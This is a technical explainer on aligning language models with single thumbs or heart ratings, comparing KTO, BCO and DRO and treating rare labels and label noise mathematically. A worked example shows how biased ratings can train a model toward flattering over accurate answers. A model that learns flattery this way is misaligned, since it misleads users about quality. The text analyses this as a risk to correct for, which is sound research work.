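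KTO can also learn too little from easy prompts. With equal weights, the average push on an answer's probability is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of users who approve. Both birthday messages have approval well above 50%, so KTO pushes both upwards. If they were the only possible answers, they couldn't both rise, and training on a fixed set of ratings would leave the good one with a probability of about 55%. DPO with β = 1 and enough comparisons would raise that to 91%. For the bug fix, KTO pushes the good answer up and the poor one down, so the good one keeps gaining. A real model has many other answers whose probability can fall, but the calculation shows that a shared reference point can change the result of training as well as its speed.

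The same formula makes KTO favour majorities. If 60% of users like a blunt style and 40% dislike it, KTO on average pushes the model towards being blunt with everyone. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that resolving disagreements this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### BCO: a classifier inside the policy

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, offer an explanation of why single labels can work nearly as well as comparisons. In their method, BCO, the policy itself acts as the classifier. Its score for an answer is the implied reward, including the factor β. Let a be the score of a liked answer and b the score of a disliked answer to the same prompt. The two losses are

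- DPO: −log σ(a − b) = log(1 + e^(b−a))
- cross-entropy: −log σ(a) − log σ(−b) = log((1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b))

Multiplying out the brackets in the cross-entropy gives 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b. This is the DPO expression plus two positive terms, so the cross-entropy is always larger than the DPO loss. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Cross-entropy has a separate term for each answer, so the developer doesn't need to pair liked answers with disliked ones.

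The ceiling can be far above the DPO loss. With a = 1 and b = −1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the cross-entropy is 0.63. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the DPO loss at 0.13 but raises the cross-entropy to 2.15. BCO therefore subtracts a reward shift δ from every score. The extra terms are smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. In the second case, that means δ = 3, which brings the cross-entropy back to 0.63. In training, δ is the midpoint between the average scores of all liked and all disliked answers, smoothed over time. Like KTO's reference point, it is the same for all prompts.

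The bound also assumes that liked and disliked answers come from the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues point out that if an assistant writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs up will be for writing and most of its thumbs down for code. They correct for this by giving each disliked answer the weight

P(thumbs up | prompt) / P(thumbs down | prompt)

A small separate classifier estimates these probabilities from the prompt alone. With 1,000 ratings for each request in the example, each of the 50 disliked birthday messages gets a weight of 19, and each of the 600 disliked bug fixes gets a weight of two-thirds. The weighted totals, 950 and 400, match the numbers of liked answers.

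This removes much of the effect of prompt difficulty. Apart from the shift, the score that minimises the weighted cross-entropy is the answer's log-odds of approval minus the prompt's overall log-odds of approval. The good birthday message scores 1.65 and the poor one −0.63, while the good bug fix scores 0.81 and the poor one −0.98. For both requests, the good answer now scores above zero and the poor one below it.

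The correction does make rare labels very influential, so one accidental thumbs down on a birthday message counts as 19. Cross-entropy also doesn't discount labels that the policy contradicts, as KTO tends to. The weights also depend on how accurate the small classifier is on each prompt.

### Learning a baseline for each prompt

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, estimate the missing term directly. Their method, DRO, trains a second network to output a value V(x) for each prompt, which takes the place of β log Z(x). The loss for one rated answer is

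½ · ( label − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) )²

The loss is provably lowest when the policy is optimal and V(x) is the correct value, as long as the data cover every answer the reference model could give.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and the best V(x) is the prompt's approval rate, which is 95% for the birthday message and 40% for the bug fix. A thumbs up therefore counts as +0.05 for the birthday message and +0.60 for the bug fix, and a thumbs down counts as −0.95 and −0.40 respectively. Averaged over users, these values make the good birthday message more likely and the poor one less likely, because the poor one's 91% approval is below the prompt's 95%.

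Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for assuming that the missing term is the same for every prompt in a batch. Their theory shows that one shared value leads to the best policy if all prompts have the same correct value, which is unlikely when some requests are much easier than others. But if nearly every prompt has only one rating, the network that estimates V(x) must infer a prompt's difficulty from similar prompts, and it can make the same mistakes as a classifier.

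### What the original experiments tested

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion on three public datasets of human preferences. They used the comparisons directly for DPO. For KTO, they split each comparison into two single ratings, marking the chosen answer as liked and the rejected answer as disliked. GPT-4 judged the results. When the models had first gone through the usual fine-tuning, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better than DPO on the Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters.

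KTO was also tested with only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. GPT-4 still preferred the answers of a Mistral-7B model trained this way to the dataset's reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 65% for KTO on all the data and 60% for DPO. When people judged instead, KTO on all the data won 73% of 214 comparisons and DPO won 62%.

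These results show that the loss works without pairs, but they don't test how well it works when easy prompts have higher approval rates than hard ones, as they do in real thumbs data. Splitting a comparison gives every prompt one liked and one disliked answer, so every prompt has an approval rate of 50%. Picking one of the two answers at random gives each prompt an even chance of either label.

Jung and colleagues came closer to real conditions with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored other models' answers. They counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down, which produced far fewer thumbs up for some kinds of task than for others. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B on ratings of GPT-3.5's answers and measured how often the result beat GPT-3.5:

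| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.2% |
| With reward shift | 13.8% |
| With prompt correction | 14.8% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |

KTO failed to improve the same small model on two of the three datasets they built this way, although it worked better on Mistral-7B. In another test, most of the liked answers came from one type of task and most of the disliked answers came from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both labels, KTO and uncorrected BCO made the model worse on the task that supplied most of the disliked answers. BCO with the correction still improved the model on that task. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that an uneven mix of prompts can make a model worse, not just slow its training.

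Richemond and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model preferred DRO's answers to KTO's 63% of the time for the smaller model and 58% for the larger. DRO had an advantage because it received the numerical scores, while KTO received only whether each score was above or below the batch average. Comparing two versions of DRO gives better evidence about baselines. With a single value for the whole batch, the smaller model beat its starting version 72% of the time, compared with 77% when the values could vary.

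Experiments have given conflicting results on the best shape for the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's value function with a logarithmic one, closer to cross-entropy, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Jung and colleagues found that their logarithmic loss, cross-entropy with the reward shift, did about as well as DPO on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, while KTO gained only about half as much as DPO. The two teams used different models, data and settings, so neither result establishes a general ranking.

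### Later comparisons and real users

Newer studies report mixed results with KTO. *Bathys* (2026) describes agents that search the web in many steps. Its developers labelled complete, well-supported searches as good and failed ones as bad, then trained KTO on the single labels and DPO on pairs made from the same pool. KTO produced the stronger and more stable model. They note that the pairing changed the data as well as the loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, reports unstable rewards and gradients with KTO. It tentatively attributes them to z₀ and proposes a modified version of KTO.

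*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) compared three training methods on live interactions. Crowdworkers described abstract shapes to a model, which had to select the right ones. The model's original version later judged from the workers' next messages whether they had liked each selection. Over three rounds of deployment and retraining, fine-tuning on the liked selections did best, followed by REINFORCE and then KTO. One KTO version began to produce invalid commands. The researchers suspect that repeated fine-tuning hurt KTO, since they continued from the previous round's model with KTO but started afresh with the other methods. They also suggest that the disliked selections helped so little because, when there are many possible actions, learning that one was wrong gives little information about which would have been right.

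The best-performing method raised the share of completed games from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The researchers brought back the original model in the last round to check whether the workers had simply become better at the game, and it completed only 33%. Fine-tuning on liked answers is therefore a serious option despite its simplicity, at least for a narrow task where a positive reaction usually means the model was right.

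Other recent methods use labels that don't come from ratings. Ma, Zhao and colleagues, in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt a model to one user by treating that user's data as liked and other users' data as disliked. The "disliked" label is often wrong because people share many preferences, so the method adjusts the loss to avoid penalising what users have in common.

*ToolRec* (2026) uses real user behaviour from a deployed assistant that suggests queries. Its developers chose KTO because they couldn't realistically collect both a preferred and a rejected suggestion for the same input. They treat a click as positive and no click as negative, and give each example two weights, one for how confident they are in the user's signal and one for how useful the suggestion is to the system. Training uses the larger weight for a clicked suggestion and the smaller for an ignored one,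 so an ignored suggestion counts strongly as disliked only when both weights are high. The developers tested versions of the model on live traffic, assigning 5% of users in the main market to each.

*Lean Finder* is the only one of these systems trained on explicit votes from its users, and it converted those votes into pairs. None of the studies compared KTO or BCO with DPO on thumbs ratings from a chat product. A developer could do so by showing some users one answer to rate with a thumb and others two answers to compare side by side. The developer could then train a model on each set of labels and ask a new random sample of users to judge the results.

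## What happens when one label is far rarer than the other?

At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a classifier that never predicts a heart is right 99.9% of the time, and a useful classifier can easily be less accurate than that. Suppose that 1,000 of a million answers have hearts, and a classifier flags 10,000 answers as likely to get one. If 500 of the flagged answers have hearts, the classifier has raised 9,500 false alarms and missed 500 hearts, so its accuracy is only 99.0%. Yet the answers it flagged are 50 times as likely as the average answer to have a heart.

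### Measures that work for rare labels

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really have the label, and recall is the share of answers with the label that the classifier flagged. In the example, precision is 5% and recall is 50%. The classifier that never predicts a heart has a recall of zero.

Precision depends on how common the label is in the test data. If a developer tests the same classifier on a set in which 10% of answers have hearts, recall is still 50%, but precision rises to 85% because there are fewer answers without hearts to flag by mistake. A developer who adds extra hearts to the test set will therefore measure a higher precision than the classifier will have in the product.

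Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random answer with a heart gets a higher score than a random answer without one. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but differences between topics can inflate it. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. If such conversations contained 10% of all answers and 60% of the hearts, a classifier that uses only the topic would have an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But it would give every answer to a prompt the same score, so training on its scores couldn't improve the policy.

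For reinforcement learning, the most relevant measure is how often the classifier ranks two answers to the same prompt in the same order as users would. The developer has to collect test data for this deliberately, for example through side-by-side votes.

Calibration matters when the developer uses the predicted probability itself. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the answers it gives a 2% chance of a heart do get one. Checking this takes a lot of data when hearts are rare. Among 100,000 answers with a predicted chance of 0.1%, the developer should expect 100 hearts, give or take 20. A calibrated classifier can still be useless for choosing between answers, as when 0.1% of all answers get hearts and it predicts 0.1% for every one.

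### What resampling does to the scores

Models learn from small batches of examples. If 0.1% of examples have a heart, 88% of random batches of 128 contain none. Developers therefore often raise the share of the rare label by copying the rare examples or dropping most of the common ones. Meta, for example, raised hearts to 10% of its training data.

Dropping most of the common examples can lose little information, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of rare ones. If a dataset has 1,000 answers with a heart and 999,000 without, keeping all of the first group and only 9,000 of the second removes 99% of the data but widens the margin of error of an estimated effect by only about 5%.

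Resampling does change the predicted probabilities. Let p be the true chance that an answer gets a heart, and suppose the developer keeps every answer with a heart and a random fraction k of the rest. In the new data, the odds of a heart are p / (k(1 − p)), so

new log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(1/k)

Raising the rare label's share of the data from 0.1% to 10% changes its odds from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. The natural logarithm of 111 is 4.71, so a classifier trained on the new data adds 4.71 to the log-odds it predicts for every answer. Subtracting 4.71 restores the original scale. A prediction of 50%, for example, corresponds to a true chance of 0.9%.

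If the log-odds serve as the reward, the developer doesn't need this correction. Every answer to a prompt gains the same 4.71, which cancels, and the best policy stays the same. If the predicted probability serves as the reward, the shift doesn't cancel:

| True chances for two answers | Gap in log-odds | Gap in probability | Gap in probability after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.1 points | 8.2 points |
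| 2% and 4% | 0.71 | 2 points | 12.8 points |
| 20% and 40% | 0.98 | 20 points | 2.1 points |

The better answer still scores higher in each row, but resampling changes the strength of the preference. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, resampling raises the better answer's share under the best policy from 50% to 69% in the first row and lowers it from 88% to 55% in the last. No single change to β can undo both effects. If the developer adds the probability to other rewards, such as one for safety, resampling also changes the balance between them.

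The derivation requires that an example's chance of staying in the data depends only on its label. Suppose a developer considers very short answers uninformative and drops half of the remaining ones without hearts, but keeps all those with hearts. Short answers then gain an extra log 2, or 0.69, over long answers to the same prompt, and the policy learns to be brief even though no user asked for brevity. The shift still cancels between answers to the same prompt if the sampling rate varies only with the label and the prompt.

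### Class weights in KTO

In KTO, each rated answer pushes the policy up or down directly, so there is no classifier score from which to subtract a constant. With 90 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, nine-tenths of the total push at the start of training is upwards. KTO's weights λ_D and λ_U, for liked and disliked answers, can offset this. If a share p of users approve of an answer, the average push on its probability is proportional to

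λ_D · p − λ_U · (1 − p)

KTO weights thumbs-up examples by λ_D and thumbs-down examples by λ_U. If a fraction p of users like an answer, KTO's expected push on that answer is zero when p = λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U), and KTO promotes answers above this threshold. With equal weights, the threshold is 50%, so if the assistant's average answer pleases 90% of users, KTO also promotes answers far below average. Imbalance therefore changes which answers KTO promotes, as well as how quickly it learns.

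Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × number liked) / (λ_U × number disliked) ≤ 3/2

With 90 thumbs up, 10 thumbs down and λ_D = 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives a narrower range of 1 to 4/3 for the ratio of weighted thumbs up to weighted thumbs down, which puts λ_U between 6.75 and 9. Both weights default to 1, so the developer has to raise λ_U. The threshold rises to 90%, the average approval rate, with λ_U = 9, and to 86% with λ_U = 6.

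The range favours liked answers because Ethayarajh and colleagues think most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better, which in the example means a λ_U above 9.

Class weights set one threshold for all prompts. In the earlier example, the birthday messages average 95% approval and the bug fixes 40%. With 1,000 ratings of each, there are 1,350 thumbs up and 650 thumbs down. A weighted ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down of 1 puts the threshold at 67.5%, so KTO pushes down the good bug fix, which 60% of users like. A ratio of 3/2 puts the threshold at 58%, so KTO pushes the same answer up slightly. Both settings are within the recommended range. Fixing this requires a correction for each prompt, such as BCO's weights or DRO's baseline.

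The weights can also have large effects when the labels are balanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues varied λ_D on a dataset with equal numbers of liked and disliked answers, holding λ_U at 1. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 52.6% with equal weights, 30.5% with λ_D = 0.5 and 45.4% with λ_D = 1.33. The last setting is within the recommended range, but it lowered the score by about seven points while slightly improving the model's programming score. The range is a reasonable starting point, but developers should test several values.

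Very large weights make training updates uneven. If 0.1% of answers get a heart and a developer treats the rest as disliked, λ_D needs to be about 1,000 to 1,500. In batches of 32, about 97% would contain no heart and would only make answers less likely. In the remaining batches, a single heart would outweigh all the other answers combined. Duplicating the hearted answers instead gives the same average update in steadier steps. With either method, one accidental heart counts as much as a thousand answers without one.

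### Experiments that remove most of one label

To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the liked answers before training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. When there was one liked answer for every ten disliked ones, they set the weight on liked answers (λ_D) to 13.33 and the weight on disliked answers (λ_U) to 1. The model still outperformed the same Llama model trained with DPO.

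In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) started with about 13,500 rated answers and removed liked ones in some runs and disliked ones in others. They weighted the answers so that both labels had the same total influence. They used a version of KTO adapted to LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Removing either kind of answer made the model worse, but removing liked answers did much more damage. They conclude that liked examples contribute more to alignment.

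A harsher test gave more surprising results. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split about 170,000 comparisons into single ratings, then discarded 99% of the liked answers or 99% of the disliked ones. They trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO and with their own method, PRO, weighting the rare label so that both sides counted equally. Another language model then compared the results with the answers people had preferred in the original data:

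| Method | Win rate with 1% of liked answers | Win rate with 1% of disliked answers |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 22.6% | 48.3% |
| PRO, α = 2.5 | 5.6% | 48.9% |
| PRO, α = 10 | 35.2% | 50.6% |
| PRO, α = 17.5 | 57.2% | 47.8% |
| PRO, α = 25 | 52.0% | 47.9% |

With few liked answers, KTO and the default version of PRO produced models that repeated themselves and wrote meaningless text. Balanced weights didn't prevent this. Even when 1,700 liked answers are weighted to count as much as 170,000 disliked ones, they are still less varied.

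A likely reason is that a disliked answer shows the model what to avoid but not what to write instead. Training can lower an answer's log-probability without limit but can't raise it above zero. When training pushes down many fluent answers, the probability they lose moves to other outputs, which can include nonsense.

Guo and colleagues first raised β tenfold and a hundredfold to keep the model closer to the reference model, but this didn't help. PRO has a second setting, α, which controls the strength of a penalty for departing from the reference model. Guo and colleagues explain that this penalty can pull on the model only up to a maximum. Raising β makes the pull reach that maximum sooner, while raising α increases the maximum itself, so only α can hold back a strong push in one direction.

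With α = 17.5, the model trained on 1% of the liked answers did better than PRO with its default α on the full dataset, which had a 53.4% win rate. This is the best of four settings on one model, so the exact advantage may not hold elsewhere. But it complicates Jindal and colleagues' conclusion, because the few liked answers evidently contained enough information to train a good model, and the collapse seems to have come from the unrestrained push away from disliked answers.

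Training can also work with a single label. According to Hugging Face's documentation, some users have run KTO successfully on only liked or only disliked answers. Hugging Face recommends a low learning rate when training on disliked answers alone, which fits Guo and colleagues' results.

All of these experiments removed labels at random. In a chat product, users' choices make one label rare, and those choices can depend on the answer.

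### When no reaction counts as a dislike

A heart button gives the developer no negative labels, only hearts and silence. Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, met it in molecular biology. A specialised database listed proteins with a certain function, but a protein missing from the list might have the function too. They assume that the listed examples are a completely random sample of all the positive ones. For hearts, this means that each user who likes an answer has the same chance c of marking it, whatever the answer. If users never put a heart on an answer they dislike, then

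P(heart | x, y) = c · P(liked | x, y)

A classifier that predicts hearts therefore ranks answers in the same order as one that predicts liking. In a simulation, Elkan and Noto marked only 20% of 500 positive examples and mixed the rest with 1,000 negative ones. After they divided the classifier's predictions by their estimate of c, its boundary was nearly the same as that of a classifier trained on all the true labels, at least where there were many examples.

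The ranking of answers stays the same, but the gaps between good answers shrink. Suppose 99% of users like one answer and 90% like another. If the reward is the log-odds of liking, β = 1, and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the best policy chooses the better answer 92% of the time. When hearts are rare because users give them to only a small fraction c of the answers they like, the log-odds of a heart are almost exactly log c + log P(liked). The constant log c cancels, leaving a gap of only log(0.99/0.90), or 0.095, so the best policy chooses the better answer only 52% of the time. A thumbs down would separate these two answers far better, because ten times as many users dislike the second one.

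If c, the share of pleased readers who leave a heart, depends on the answer, the ranking can reverse. For example, a plain answer to a question about a sprained ankle might please 80% of readers, of whom 0.1% leave a heart, while a warm answer pleases 70%, of whom 0.3% leave a heart. The heart rates are then 0.08% and 0.21%, so the classifier scores the warm answer much higher, although fewer people liked it, because it has learned which answers people react to. The low scores that Meta's reward model sometimes gave to valid refusals are an extreme case.

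As with other topic effects, c is less of a problem if it varies only by topic. But users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so c may also depend on whether the answer sounds like a goodbye.

Elkan and Noto also show how to correct the labels when c is constant. If g is the predicted chance of a heart, each answer without one counts partly as liked, with a weight of

w = (1 − c)/c × g/(1 − g)

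and partly as disliked, with a weight of 1 − w. If c is 0.2% and g is 0.16%, w is 80%.

This formula requires an estimate of c. Elkan and Noto average the classifier's predictions over held-out examples known to be positive. Their proof assumes that any example with the same features as a known positive is certain to be positive too, which is reasonable for proteins that either have a function or don't, but chat users disagree about the same answer. If every answer pleases 80% of readers and c is 0.2%, the classifier predicts 0.16% for every answer, so the estimate of c is also 0.16%. The formula then gives every answer a 100% chance of pleasing a reader, instead of 80%.

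Newer methods allow c to vary, but they need other information or assumptions. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that existing approaches either estimate a separate marking probability for each example or restrict how the marking can work, and proposes a more general assumption. Wang and colleagues separately estimate how inclined a user is to react and whether the user liked the answer. But in their simulations, they set the chance of a reaction according to whether the user liked the answer, so we can learn little from the results about reactions that depend on tone.

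A survey of random users can measure c in the same way that it can reveal how often satisfied users press a thumb. In the ankle example, about 400 survey replies for each version would estimate the share of users who liked it to within five percentage points. Dividing the rate at which each version received hearts by that share gives a c of roughly 0.1% for the plain answer and 0.3% for the warm one, which is enough to rank the two correctly again on average.

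## What do wrong labels do, and can they be corrected?

Most wrong labels from a heart button come from users who like an answer but leave no heart. Thumbs can be wrong in both directions, since a user may approve code that later turns out not to run, or press thumbs down by accident while scrolling. The false-down rate is the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and the false-up rate is the chance that a bad answer gets a good one.

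Both rates depend on whether the label is meant to record that the user liked the answer or that the answer was accurate, so the same ratings can have almost no errors for one purpose and many for the other. In the examples below, a good answer is one the user would approve of after checking it.

If p is the true approval rate, meaning the share of users who would approve after checking, then the share who press thumbs up is

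observed approval rate = (1 − false-down) · p + false-up · (1 − p)

The first term covers good answers that get a thumbs up, and the second covers bad answers that get one. If users put a heart on one in 500 of the answers they like and on none of the others, and a missing heart counts as a thumbs down, the false-down rate is 99.8% and the false-up rate is zero.

### Three kinds of noise

Noise is uniform when every answer, good or bad, is equally likely to get the wrong label, as when accidental taps hit either thumb equally often. It is label-dependent when good and bad answers have different error rates, but the rate is the same for all answers within each group. For example, polite users might give bad answers a thumbs up more often than they give good answers a thumbs down. Noise is content-dependent when the error rate varies with the answer itself, for instance because a confident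 tone makes mistakes harder to notice.

The formula can also be written as false-up + (1 − false-down − false-up) · p, a straight line in p. With uniform or label-dependent noise, every answer lies on the same line. The line slopes upwards if the two error rates add up to less than 1, so better answers still get more thumbs up.

Suppose 20% of raters who approve of an answer give it a thumbs down (the false-down rate), and 10% of those who disapprove give it a thumbs up (the false-up rate). An answer with a true approval rate of 80% then gets thumbs up from 66% of raters, and one with a true rate of 60% gets them from 52%. The better answer still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 2.4 times as many ratings. A gap 0.7 times as large would by itself require about twice as many (1/0.7²), and the rest of the increase arises because ratings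 vary more when approval is closer to 50%.

The smaller gap still trains the model toward the better answer, but less strongly. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the best policy chooses the better answer 64% of the time instead of 73%. Lowering β to about 0.6 would bring this back to 73%.

Label-dependent noise also changes which thumbs-up rate corresponds to 50% approval. In this example, that rate is 45%, so a developer who sees 47% might conclude that most users disliked the answer, when 53% would have approved of it. This matters for methods such as KTO that promote answers above a fixed approval rate.

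Noise that depends on an answer's content can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose 70% of users would approve of an accurate answer after checking it, and users press the wrong thumb 10% of the time whether or not they approve. The answer then gets 66% thumbs up. Suppose 50% would approve of a flattering answer after checking it, but half of the others press thumbs up anyway, and everyone who would approve presses thumbs up. That answer gets 75%. With β = 0.2, the best policy for the true rates gives the accurate answer 99% of the time, while the best policy for the observed rates gives it 10% of the time.

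These error rates are invented, and reversing the ranking takes a large bias, since the flattering answer overtakes the accurate one only when its false-up rate passes 32%. But if the flattering answer's true approval rate were 68% and its false-down rate 10%, a false-up rate just above 15% would be enough. Small biases therefore matter most when the competing answers are similar in quality, which is common when a good model writes several answers to one prompt.

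### Does a large volume of ratings average the noise away?

People often defend thumbs data on the grounds that individual mistakes cancel out in a large dataset. The two examples give different results. This table shows the approximate chance that the worse answer ends up with the higher share of thumbs up:

| Ratings per answer | No errors (80% vs 60%) | Same error rates for both (66% vs 52%) | Flattery example (66% vs 75%) |
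|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6% | 15% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2% | 92% |
| 400 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.7% |

More ratings solve the problem when both answers have the same error rates, but in the flattery example they make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

When label noise depends on content, held-out ratings contain the same bias as the training ratings, so testing on them won't reveal it. A classifier that overrates flattery, for example, will score well. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) notes that the AUC is robust to label noise that doesn't depend on content, so developers can use ratings with that kind of noise to choose between two classifiers.

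Even uniform noise can do lasting damage if a model trains on the same ratings too many times. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, simulated a deployed system that finds out only whether its choices were right. A small language model chose one of ten topics for each of 5,000 messages from bank customers. Yuan then flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the recorded outcomes at random.

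The model was right 85.1% of the time before this training. Training it to the end with 30% of outcomes flipped cut its accuracy to 73.4%, because it memorised the wrong outcomes. Yuan avoided this with early stopping, setting aside a tenth of the feedback and keeping the version of the model that best predicted it. That version was only 4.1 points less accurate than a model trained on correct feedback, and still better than the starting model. The held-out feedback also contained flips, but they were independent of those in the training data, so memorising the training errors didn't help the model predict them. Early stopping worked at all three noise levels, but Yuan ran each level only once.

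### How often raters get it wrong

Few studies have measured how often people give wrong feedback. Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback*, showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers 2,000 predictions from each of two weak text classifiers. One classifier judged whether phrases from film reviews were positive or negative, and the other sorted news articles into 20 topics. The workers marked each prediction as accurate or inaccurate, or said they didn't know. The average error in their feedback was 27% for the film reviews and 34% for the news.

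For the news articles, workers approved 79% of correct predictions and rejected only 55% of incorrect ones. For the reviews, they approved 76% and rejected 70%. If all remaining responses count as errors, the two error rates for news add up to 0.66, which shrinks the measured gap between good and bad answers to about a third of its true size. Some workers approved nearly everything, even though all of them had good records on the site.

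These rates are higher than developers often assume. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. Chat users know better than hired workers what they wanted, but they often ask because they don't know the answer, so neither figure necessarily applies to them.

Sharma and colleagues then trained the classifiers on simulated feedback with the measured error rates. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.0% on the news and from 77.4% to 85.2% on film reviews. With perfect feedback, it reached 75.1% and 88.6% respectively. Even quite unreliable feedback therefore helped. Replacing the usual loss with one designed to resist noise added only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

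In further simulations, feedback that was right half the time left accuracy roughly unchanged. Feedback that was right only 30% of the time made both classifiers worse. These results agree with the formula, because the line is flat when the error rates add up to 1 and slopes downwards when they add up to more.

### A loss that corrects for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, it can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived such a loss for label-dependent noise. Write d for the false-down rate, u for the false-up rate, and L₁ and L₀ for the ordinary losses if the correct label is thumbs up or thumbs down. The aim is to find two new losses, A for an observed thumbs up and B for an observed thumbs down, that satisfy

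- for a good answer: (1 − d) · A + d · B = L₁
- for a bad answer: u · A + (1 − u) · B = L₀

A good answer gets a thumbs up with probability 1 − d and a thumbs down with probability d, so the first equation makes its average loss equal to the loss it would have with a correct label. The second does the same for bad answers. Solving the pair gives

- A = ((1 − u) · L₁ − d · L₀) / (1 − d − u)
- B = ((1 − d) · L₀ − u · L₁) / (1 − d − u)

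With d = 0.2 and u = 0.1, A is 1.29 · L₁ − 0.29 · L₀. A thumbs up now counts for more than one ordinary thumbs up, and part of a thumbs down is subtracted to offset the undeserved ones. With enough data, a classifier trained this way predicts

p = (observed approval rate − u) / (1 − d − u)

which turns 66% back into 80% and 52% back into 60%.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 1 − d − u magnifies random error along with the gap. With 100 ratings, the 66% figure has a standard error of 4.7 points, which the correction raises to 6.8. If both error rates were 0.4, the correction would multiply random error by five, and the developer would need about 25 times as many ratings to get the original precision back.

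Yuan applied the same inversion to the model's predicted chances of success. With 20% of outcomes flipped, the inversion reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 16.4 points to 5.1, and with 30% flipped, from 21.4 points to 6.8.

Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two labels differently is enough to correct for noise when a decision needs only a yes or no. Noise shifts the halfway point, to 45% in the example, and the weights shift the decision threshold to match. On artificial data, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

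Both approaches need the error rates, or settings that stand in for them. Natarajan and colleagues treat the rates as known in their proofs and choose them by cross-validation in their experiments. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck in using such methods, because estimating the rates takes extra assumptions, clean labels or several noisy labels for each example. Thumbs alone aren't enough to determine the error rates, since an observed rate of 66% could come from a true rate of 80% with the errors above, a true rate of 70% with 10% errors in both directions, or a true rate of 66% with no errors.

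One pair of error rates also can't correct the flattery example. Whatever the developer assumes for d and u, the correction applies the same formula to every observed rate and keeps their order, so 75% stays above 66%. The developer needs separate error rates for each kind of answer. With the right ones, the accurate answer's 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 70%, and the flattering answer's 75% becomes (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 50%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the unbiased loss to error rates that may differ for every example. The mathematics hardly changes, but the developer has to estimate far more rates.

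### Label smoothing and robust DPO

For comparisons, the equivalent error is a flip, in which the dataset lists the worse answer as the preferred one. Suppose this happens at random to a share ε of pairs. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of as certain. Let L(y₁, y₂) be the DPO loss when y₁ is the chosen answer and y₂ the rejected one. The smoothed version, called conservative DPO, is

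(1 − ε) · L(y₁, y₂) + ε · L(y₂, y₁)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

( (1 − ε) · L(y₁, y₂) − ε · L(y₂, y₁) ) / (1 − 2ε)

This is the unbiased loss with both error rates equal to ε. If 90% of people prefer the first of two answers and 20% of the labels are flipped, the dataset shows a preference of 74%. With unlimited data, ordinary DPO learns 74%, robust DPO recovers 90%, and conservative DPO learns 64%, because the noise has already weakened the preference and smoothing moves it even closer to 50%. Smoothing can stop a model from becoming overconfident about a few examples, but it doesn't undo the noise.

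Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the share of labels that are flipped. That is 1.6 times as much data when 10% of labels are flipped, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

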